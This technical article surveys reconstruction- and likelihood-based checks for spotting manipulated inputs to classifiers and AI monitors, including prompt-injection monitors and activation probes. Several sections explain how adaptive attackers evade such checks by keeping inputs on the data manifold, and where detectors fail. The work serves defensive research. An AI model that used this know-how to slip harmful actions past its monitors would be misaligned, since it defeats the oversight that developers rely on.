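# Reconstruction Checks for Detecting Manipulated Inputs to AI Monitors

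## Checking an input by reconstructing it

A reconstruction check is a test for tampering with the input to a machine-learning model. A separate network compresses the input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The check then compares the copy with the original, flags the input if the two differ too much, and otherwise passes it as normal.

The idea comes from anomaly detection, the search for faulty products, fraudulent payments and other observations that break the usual pattern. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) count reconstruction among the earliest and most common neural-network methods in that field in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Security researchers later used it against deliberately manipulated images. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built an early system of this kind to protect image classifiers. A more recent proposal is to protect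 AI monitors in the same way.

### What a monitor reads

An AI monitor is a model that checks another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags anything that looks dangerous. Demand for monitors has grown with the use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents behave as intended. They therefore describe using monitors to block harmful actions before they take effect as a core approach. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists the behaviours to detect as mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies.

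Many monitors read text. Taylor and colleagues report that it is now common to give a language model the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before acting), or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Other monitors take images as input. OpenAI (2025) described one in the system card for o3 Operator, an agent that uses websites by looking at the screen. Material in a web page or an email can induce such an agent to do something its user does not want, which is known as prompt injection. The monitor checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if anything looks suspicious. In OpenAI's evaluation, the agent on its own was susceptible to 20% of the injections, and the company called the monitor the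 primary layer of defence.

A third source is the system's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it produces an output. A small classifier called a probe reads them while the system runs. Probes began as a tool for finding out what information a network holds at which layer (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They take little extra compute because they reuse numbers the network has already computed, and they can also be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to recognise misuse of a large language model for hacking. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor that read the text with a full language model. Developers also combine types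 of monitor. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, then passes cases to a model-based reviewer and then to investigative agents.

An attacker can alter each of these inputs. The owner of a website controls the pixels that end up in the screenshot. A user can reword a request. Nobody outside the developer can write to the activations directly, but they depend on the text that the system reads, so an attacker can search for text that makes them look harmless. In every case the attacker wants the monitor to misjudge an input that still does its harm. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. An adversarial example resembles the original, often so closely that a person sees no difference,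 but it changes the model's answer to one that the attacker prefers.

Most experiments on reconstruction checks use them to protect image classifiers, which are simpler than monitors. An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into categories. The term "protected model" refers to either a classifier or a monitor.

### How the check works

The defender first trains an autoencoder on a collection of normal inputs. Its encoder *e* turns an input *x* into a code *e(x)*, usually with far fewer numbers than *x* has, and its decoder *d* turns the code into a copy *d(e(x))*. Training adjusts both to minimize the average squared distance between inputs and copies. The short code limits what the network can copy. Ruff and colleagues point out that without some restriction, the best solution is to pass every input through unchanged. A network that did so would copy a manipulated input as faithfully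 as a clean one.

When a new input arrives, the check computes its reconstruction error,

*r(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖*,

where the bars stand for a distance, usually the ordinary Euclidean one. The check flags the input if *r(x)* exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender takes clean inputs that played no part in the training, measures their errors, and decides what share of false alarms is tolerable. With 10,000 clean inputs and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold goes just high enough that no more than 100 of them lie above it.

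The method's main attraction is that it needs no examples of attacks. A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. The autoencoder learns only what normal inputs look like, so anything that departs from them should stand out, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The expectation that a manipulated input will come back as a poor copy rests on an assumption about the shape of data. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Pictures of handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of it, and one can turn one digit picture into another by changing a few properties, such as slant, thickness, size and the curve of a stroke. The manifold assumption, as Ruff and colleagues state it, is that the data lie at least approximately on a surface (a manifold)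 with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A crumpled sheet of paper is similar, since it is still a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional room.

The copies the decoder can produce also form a low-dimensional surface, because its code has only a few numbers. Training pulls this surface towards the normal data. If tampering pushes an input off the surface, the decoder cannot reproduce it exactly, because every copy lies on the surface. The reconstruction error is therefore at least as large as the distance from the input to the nearest point on the surface.

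That last step follows from geometry and always holds, but earlier steps are uncertain. The decoder's surface may fit the normal data badly, missing some clean inputs or including regions where no normal data lie. Tampering may also leave the input on the surface.

The error can also be high for an input that nobody tampered with, if the input is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind the model was not trained on. For example, an autoencoder trained only on English web pages may reconstruct a Thai page badly, and the error alone is not enough to tell that page from an attack.

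An autoencoder is the simplest tool for reconstructing an input. Some checks use a generative model, which models how the data are distributed and can produce new examples or score given ones by their likelihood, the probability density it assigns to an input. Ruff and colleagues show that, for the simplest linear method, minimising the reconstruction error gives the same answer as fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the data, and that under similar assumptions a high error marks a region where data are rare. For most autoencoders, however, the motivation is purely geometric.

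### What to compare with what

The check as described compares the input with its copy, number by number. It needs nothing from the protected model, and one autoencoder can serve several models that read the same kind of input. However, the check can miss a perturbation too faint to see. Such a perturbation adds little to the distance between the input and its copy, and the reconstruction error that every clean input has can hide it.

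The defender can also run the protected model on both the input and the copy and measure how far apart the two answers are. For a normal input, the answers should agree. An attacker chooses the change for its effect on the answer, so a copy that loses even a little of the change can produce a very different answer. Meng and Chen found that their classifiers' answers could differ sharply even where the reconstruction error was small. This check requires at least one more run of the protected model for each input.

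The check can also compare meanings. Another network reduces the input and the copy to vectors that represent their content, and the check measures the distance between the vectors. Closeness in pixels is a poor guide to content. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat, which can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog with similar fur than to other cats. Comparing meanings is necessary when the copy legitimately differs from the original in its details, for instance when a language model paraphrases a text or an image generator redraws a picture from a description. A word-by-word comparison would then flag every input. But an attacker can also try to fool the network that extracts the meaning, and this comparison cannot detect tampering that leaves the meaning intact in both the input and the copy.

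### Attackers and scores

An experiment on any of these checks has to limit how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and it might be 0.1 on any single pixel where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Budgets make experiments comparable, and they reflect an interest in changes that people do not notice. But they describe some attackers of monitors poorly. Someone who owns a web page, for example, can redesign all of it.

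Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. An attacker who cannot see the answers can build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real system. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its trained parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but NIST says testers make it to measure a system against the worst case.

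These labels can be ambiguous when a system has both a classifier and a defence. Meng and Chen assume throughout that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, so their labels describe only knowledge of the defence. They call an attack black-box when the attacker does not know the defence's parameters, and grey-box when the attacker knows everything about the defence except those parameters. Even their black-box attacker would count as grey-box under NIST's definitions, or as white-box if one considered only the classifier.

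An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Against a reconstruction check, the attacker looks for an input that fools the protected model and also reconstructs well. An attacker may know every parameter of the classifier and still run a standard, non-adaptive attack that ignores the autoencoder. Stopping that attack is little evidence that the defence would stop a better-informed attacker.

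One measure of a check is its false positive rate, the share of untouched inputs that it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most alarms are false. Another measure is the undetected rate, the share of all attack attempts that both fool the protected model and pass the check. If 90 of 100 attempts fool the model and the check flags 81 of those 90, it has caught 90% of the successful attacks and missed 9, so the undetected rate is 9%. The rate counts all attempts because an attacker who aims for a low reconstruction error may fool the model less often, and a figure for the check alone would not show this.

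Many experiments report the AUROC instead, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random manipulated input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with more false alarms than an operator would accept, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false positive rate of 1%.

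### An example in three dimensions

If inputs consist of three numbers and the third is always zero in normal inputs, the normal inputs fill a plane. An autoencoder with a two-number code can learn this plane exactly. It keeps the first two numbers of any input and sets the third to zero, which projects the input onto the plane. More generally, Ruff and colleagues note that an autoencoder built from linear networks recovers the same flat subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

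The protected model computes a score as a weighted sum of the three numbers, with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8). A higher score means "harmless", so the attacker wants to raise it. The third number never varies in normal data, so nothing in the training data would have penalised the large weight on it.

An attacker who does not know about the check and can move the input by a distance of 1 moves it in the direction of the weights, because that raises the score most. This raises the score by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0, but it also lifts the input 0.8 above the plane. The projection removes that part, so the reconstruction error is 0.8.

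An attacker who knows about the check stays in the plane and moves along the first axis, so the copy is identical to the input. A step of length 1 now gains only 0.6, so the attacker needs a step of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to gain the full 1.0.

| Attacker | Length of step | Gain in score | Reconstruction error | Gain left in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
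| Aware of the check | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Aware, with a longer step | 1.67 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

So the check makes the attack take two-thirds more effort, but it catches none of the aware attacker's inputs. Comparing the model's answers does not help. For the unaware attacker, the scores of the input and its copy differ by 0.64, which is a clear signal. The aware attacker's input is reconstructed perfectly, so the input and copy are the same point, with the same score and meaning, and all three comparisons fail.

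How much larger a step the aware attacker needs because of the check depends on the protected model. If the part of the model's weights that lies in the plane had length 0.1 instead of 0.6, the attacker would need a step ten times as long as without the check, and under a fixed budget the attack might fail. If all the weight lay in the plane, even an attacker unaware of the check would leave no error. The check helps most when the protected model is most sensitive to directions in which normal data never vary.

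Real data are noisier than this example. Clean inputs scatter a little around the surface, so the threshold has to be above zero to let them pass, and an attacker can use that margin. With a threshold of 0.1, an aware attacker with a step of length 1 can move 0.1 above the plane and gain about 0.68. In another way, the example makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because its plane is infinite while real data fill only a patch of their surface. A long step along the surface may end somewhere just as abnormal as a point off it. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) therefore measures the size of the code as well as the reconstruction error, since an input can reconstruct well and still have a code unlike that of any normal input.

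### Does tampering raise the error, and must it?

The two attackers in the example correspond to two questions. The first is whether tampering raises the reconstruction error when attackers use ordinary methods, and the second is whether tampering must raise it whatever the attacker tries. It is easy to mistake evidence on one question for evidence on the other.

Early evidence favours reconstruction checks against ordinary attacks. The 2020 work on layer-wise autoencoders trained one autoencoder for each of several layers of a classifier, using only normal data, and then applied various attacks at increasing strength. As the perturbations grew stronger, the reconstruction errors of the adversarial examples moved further from those of normal data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) likewise concluded that regular adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold.

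A plausible reason is that a classifier divides the whole space into regions, including the vast parts where it has never seen data. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that the boundary between two classes may be much easier to reach through those parts than along the surface. An attack that follows the steepest direction will tend to go that way. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) shows the same split as the example above, using real pictures. It approximates the surface with a strongly compressing autoencoder, computes a standard attack, and separates the perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. On a photograph of an aeroplane, the part along the surface tends to alter the aeroplane itself.

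An attacker does not have to leave the surface. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* also found adversarial examples on it by adjusting the codes of generative models trained separately for each class, though these were significantly harder to obtain than regular ones. On small pictures of characters and clothing, the changes were meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reported higher success rates for two kinds of approximately on-surface attack than for off-surface ones.

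These findings differ on how hard the search is, and neither settles the question. Nobody has the true surface of natural images, so each experiment uses its own approximation, and an example that lies on one model's surface may lie off another's. Both findings indicate that such attacks exist. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* gives a reason to expect some of them against any classifier. Where classes overlap in the data, even the best possible model makes errors, and an attacker can look for inputs there without leaving the surface.

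Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of distance from normal data. *Fortified Networks* (2018) draws on a known result about denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise from their inputs. The difference between the autoencoder's copy and the input points in the direction in which the model's estimate of the data density rises fastest. The error is therefore zero at a peak in the density, as a defender would want, but it is also zero wherever else the density is level, including the bottom of a valley or a pass between two peaks. For this reason, *Fortified Networks* treats reconstruction error as a practical heuristic. Normal points are sure to have the lower error only if every one of them sits on a peak and the density is level nowhere else.

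## Unfamiliar images that generative models accept as normal

Anomaly detection is an easier test of reconstruction error than security is, because the inputs are merely unfamiliar and nobody is trying to evade the detector. If reconstruction error fails to flag even these inputs, a defender has little reason to trust it against deliberate evasion.

### Poor copies and good ones

Reconstruction error sometimes separates familiar from unfamiliar images very well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) measures it in a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps. In exact arithmetic, reversing the steps returns the original image, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors grow wherever the flow stretches space strongly. Osada and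 colleagues argue that this happens just off the surface of normal data, where the density changes abruptly. They also shift each code before decoding it, moving less typical codes further, so that unfamiliar images are reconstructed even less accurately. They report an average AUROC above 0.95 on ILSVRC2012, a large collection of photographs, though this score reflects the deliberate shift as well as the flow's own reconstruction error.

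Autoencoders with a short code can fail on the same task. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) studied the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training keeps these distributions close to a fixed bell-shaped one, so that decoding a random draw from the fixed distribution produces a new image. One VAE was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and then given handwritten digits from MNIST. Another was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then given pictures of house numbers from SVHN. Both VAEs reconstructed the unfamiliar images surprisingly well. The paper shows this with sample pictures and gives no error rates, but a threshold on reconstruction error would have trouble flagging images copied that closely.

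Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain how this can happen. They prove that for linear autoencoders in general, every point on the flat surface of possible copies has an error of exactly zero, however far it lies from the training data. The three-dimensional example above illustrates this result.

Most practical autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a single two-dimensional cluster. It reproduced points well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the region where the normal points lay. Sigmoid units, which level off for large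 inputs, removed this problem. But when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder also gave low errors in a band between them, where there were no data.

Bouman and Heskes then tested an image autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Its code had only two numbers, so the network could not simply have learned to pass every input through. They scanned the possible codes, decoded them into images and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed those images. One image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed normal digit. In a second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, a mixture of the two shapes had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal digits.

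Because Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, their experiment does not measure how often an ordinary anomaly would fall in a region of low error. Such regions did not appear in every run. They depended on the digits and the random starting values, and some vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. A defender who has only normal data cannot tell from the errors on those data whether an autoencoder has such regions. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend looking for them before using the autoencoder, with an optimiser if the latent code is too large to scan.

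### What likelihood adds

The reconstruction error does not depend on where the code lies. A generative model can account for the code's location, because its likelihood also depends on how probable the code is.

The two measures are closely related. Suppose that the decoder's output *d(z)* is the centre of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with the same variance *σ²* for each of the *D* numbers in an image. Given the code *z*, the negative log-likelihood of an image *x* is

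*−log p(x|z) = ‖x − d(z)‖² / (2σ²) + (D/2) log(2πσ²)*.

The second term is the same for every image, so ranking images by this quantity gives the same order as ranking them by reconstruction error.

The full likelihood *p(x)* averages *p(x|z)* over all codes, each weighted by the prior *p(z)*, which is the distribution that the designer chose for the codes. That average is intractable for a VAE of realistic size, and training uses a lower bound instead:

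*log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))*.

The expectation *E* averages over the codes in the encoder's distribution *q(z|x)* for the image, so the first term is higher when the copy is better. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It penalises codes that are improbable under the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, moving the centre of the code distribution from the origin to a point 10 units away increases the KL divergence by 10²/2 = 50 nats, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood for natural logarithms. This term would therefore penalise the remote points that a linear autoencoder copies perfectly.

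The decoder in Xiao and colleagues' VAEs assigns a probability to each of 256 brightness values at every pixel. The copy term therefore uses these probabilities instead of a squared error, but it serves the same purpose.

### House numbers that outrank photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave house numbers a high likelihood, where one would expect a low one. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, then scored test images from the same dataset and from an unfamiliar one. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

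| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so each has 3,072 values. A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap. A Glow trained on SVHN scored SVHN images at 2.057 bits per value, not much better than the 2.389 from the model trained without house numbers.

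Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not help either, because SVHN scored higher throughout training. However, a model trained on SVHN does not score CIFAR-10 higher than SVHN.

Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE's likelihood can detect some unfamiliar images well and fail on others. Their VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST separated SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.999 and random noise with 1, but MNIST digits with only 0.201. The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 scored 1 on noise, 0.193 on SVHN and 0.008 on MNIST. An AUROC near zero means that the model almost always assigns unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the reversed detector would accept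 all the noise.

Newer models share the weakness. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found it again in Glow, most clearly where the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) demonstrated it in a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, a much stronger image generator than Glow that produces pictures by removing noise step by step.

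### Reasons that would apply to a perfect model

Part of the explanation may be that likelihood is a density, and a region of high density can still contain very little probability. A standard Gaussian in *D* dimensions has the log-density

*log p(x) = −(D/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2*,

which is highest at the centre, where *x* = 0. Take *D* = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A sample consists of 3,072 independent numbers whose squares average 1, so *‖x‖²* is about 3,072. The sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, and its log-density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats below the centre's.

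But samples almost never fall near the centre, because all 3,072 numbers would have to be small at once. The standard deviation of *‖x‖²* is √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78, so nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the centre, called the typical set. The chance of landing within half the usual distance is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. A point at the centre is therefore very abnormal, even though it has a higher density than almost any sample.

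Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use the same geometry to argue that the failure does not necessarily mean that a generative model is bad. In support, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect SVHN. The AUROC was 0.02, worse than the 0.16 from PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), so the ranking can be reversed without a deep network.

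Nalisnick and colleagues offer a related explanation based on variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, but pixel values vary less in SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-density around the shared average by a parabola. The difference in expected log-likelihood then depends on the parabola's curvature and the difference in variance. Because the parabola opens downwards, the dataset with less variance scores higher. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the approximation predicts a higher score for SVHN whatever the trained parameters are, which is consistent with averaging several models failing to fix the problem. It also predicts that reducing contrast raises the likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

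Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude, and ordinary Glow is more complicated. Its log-likelihood is the log-density of the code plus a term for how much the flow stretches space around the image. The codes of SVHN images had a slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 images, but the stretching term more than made up for it. The high scores of SVHN images in this model therefore did not come from having codes near the centre of the Gaussian. However, when Nalisnick and colleagues made the stretching constant, SVHN images still scored higher than CIFAR-10 images.

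A more general argument comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. If images come from a distribution *Q*, their average log-likelihood under a model *P* is

*−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)*,

where the entropy *H(Q)* measures how unpredictable the images are. The first term does what a detector needs, since it falls as *Q* moves away from the model. The entropy has nothing to do with the model. Varied photographs have high entropy, which lowers their average score even under a perfect model, and simpler images may lose less from being unfamiliar than they gain from being predictable.

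Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate for images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested the entropy account indirectly by adding random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on the face photographs of CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. The entropy account predicts this rise, but an account based on smoothness would too, because noise also makes neighbouring pixels differ.

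Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge an objection to blaming entropy alone. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN image a density of zero. The KL term would then be infinite and outweigh any difference in entropy. Real models don't give these images zero density, so a poor fit far from the training data is probably part of the cause.

### What the networks contribute

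*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) argues that generative models accept unfamiliar images because of what the networks learn. Nearly all natural images have smooth patches, and a convolutional network learns such regularities from almost any collection because it processes an image through small local windows. These regularities then largely determine the likelihood the network assigns to an image, and the objects in the picture hardly matter.

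Several of their experiments support this. They trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, SVHN and the very broad 80 Million Tiny Images. The likelihoods from any two of these models had a rank correlation above 0.96, so the models put images in almost the same order whatever their training data. Glow networks trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels gave nearly the same order. In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split each image into amplitudes, which describe how much fine and coarse pattern it has, and phases, which largely determine where shapes appear. They then combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of images sharing its amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of images sharing its phases.

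They also replaced the convolutional parts of Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for local patterns. The new network was a worse model of Fashion-MNIST, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a simple density model of image features also became steadily better at spotting unfamiliar images as its fit to normal ones got worse. A defender therefore cannot assume that a better generative model will make a better detector.

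The shape of the prior may also matter. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points out that many data sets form clusters, such as shoes and trousers, while the usual prior has a single peak. A model that maps one peak smoothly onto two clusters tends to assign high likelihood to the region between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points in that region had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of normal points. A prior with two peaks lowered the region's average to −40.11. It also lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits under models trained on trousers and sneakers. But models with a single-peaked prior still gave the digits a comparatively high likelihood when trained on only trousers or only sneakers, so the region between clusters cannot be the whole explanation.

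*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested how general the preference for simple images is. It ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under flows, pixel-by-pixel predictors, a diffusion model and networks that learn image features without generating anything. Smooth, easily compressed images ranked highest and busy ones lowest. The diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++, a pixel-by-pixel predictor, which in turn had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size.

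Lu and colleagues then retrained some of the models on a single picture, the most complex one in the training set. The retrained iGPT, a pixel-by-pixel predictor, ranked the test images much as before, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. For Glow, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.89. The cause therefore cannot be an abundance of simple pictures in the training data, and Lu and colleagues do not claim to know what it is.

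The preference has exceptions. The feature network DINOv2 produced rankings almost unrelated to most of the others, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. Models also do not always rate the simplest possible image, a single flat shade, as the most likely. Under a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues measured 1.35 bits per dimension for flat images and 3.25 for clothing, where lower values mean higher likelihood. Under their VAE, flat images were less likely than clothing, at 4.21 against 3.20.

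These explanations overlap a good deal. A smooth picture compresses well, varies little from pixel to pixel and often belongs to a set with low entropy, so an experiment that changes one of these properties usually changes the others. The explanations differ mainly on whether better training would help, and evidence that the models are faulty does not rule out effects that would also occur in a perfect model.

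### Repairs

Most proposed fixes keep the generative model and change the score. If normal images fall in a typical set, the test should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Wang and colleagues tried this two-sided test with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.16 to 0.69 for SVHN but fell from 0.88 to 0.77 for CelebA faces. The faces already had low likelihoods, and the two-sided test also flags normal images with high likelihoods.

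An unfamiliar image can also have an ordinary likelihood. Osada and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian in five dimensions, where points usually lie about √5 from the centre. The point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) lies at exactly that distance, so its likelihood is ordinary and it passes, although its first coordinate is unusually large and the others are all zero.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked at more than the total. Their white-noise test predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and examines the prediction errors. These errors should be uncorrelated for normal images, but show visible structure for unfamiliar ones. The test raised the AUROC to 0.83 for SVHN and 0.97 for CelebA.

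Another repair is the likelihood ratio, which divides the likelihood under the model of normal images by the likelihood under a reference model of images in general. Both models assign higher likelihoods to smooth images, so much of that effect cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy drops out of the average completely, leaving only the distances from the incoming images to the two models. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images as the reference, which raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939. The two models have to match, however. With a PixelCNN++ as the reference for Glow, the AUROC was only 0.166. The method also requires a broad collection of other images, so it is less simple than learning from normal data alone.

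The complexity correction replaces the reference model with a file compressor such as PNG, so an image that compresses well needs a higher likelihood to pass. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that this raised Glow's AUROC from 0.088 to 0.754 when CIFAR-10 was the normal set and SVHN the unfamiliar one. With the sets swapped, the plain likelihood scored 0.983, and the correction lowered this to 0.744. The drop was larger in a VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC for random noise fell from 1 to 0.032. Noise compresses so badly that the correction outweighed the noise's low likelihood.

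Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs. They keep the decoder fixed and retune the encoder on the single image under test until the lower bound on its log-likelihood stops rising. The regret is how much the bound rose. The encoder should already be close to its best for a familiar image, so retuning raises the bound less than it does for an unfamiliar one. Because the score measures this improvement, an image that the VAE reconstructs well can still fail the check.

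This raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.201 to 0.988 for the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the AUROC on SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues retuned it too, the VAE could adapt to any image, familiar or not, and the AUROC on SVHN dropped back to 0.195. The calculation took less than 0.3 seconds per image, but the total time becomes considerable for a system that has to check many images.

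The table compares these scores for models trained on CIFAR-10. The starting points differ because the models are different. The last column gives a set that looks more like the training images.

| Repair | Model | Tested by | AUROC on SVHN, before and after | AUROC on a harder set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided likelihood | PixelCNN++ | Wang and colleagues | 0.16 → 0.69 | 0.57 (selected CIFAR-100 classes) |
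| White-noise test | PixelCNN++ | Wang and colleagues | 0.16 → 0.83 | 0.58 (selected CIFAR-100 classes) |
| PNG correction | Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 → 0.754 | 0.573 (CIFAR-100) |
| Likelihood ratio | Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 → 0.939 | 0.668 (CIFAR-100) |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.193 → 0.875 | 0.691 (LSUN, photographs of scenes) |

The drop in the last column suggests that the repairs mostly pick up differences in texture. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both ways, so a detector can separate them without using what the pictures show. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a white-noise test based on a linear model, which reached 0.95 on SVHN. When they chose CIFAR-100 classes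 with different content but a similar look, the same test reached only 0.60. A white-noise test on what a VAE failed to restore did better, at 0.84, which suggests that the pattern of reconstruction errors can be more informative than their total size.

In 2026, Lu and colleagues argued that many of the repairs improve detection by partly cancelling or inverting the preference for simple images, without correctly measuring how normal an image is. After they applied a JPEG-based complexity correction to Glow, its ranking of CIFAR-10 images still had a correlation of 0.98 with that of an uncorrected PixelCNN++. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that typicality tests, likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and likelihood regret all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses of the model's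 individual parts, but it judges inputs in batches, whereas a monitor usually has to judge a single input.

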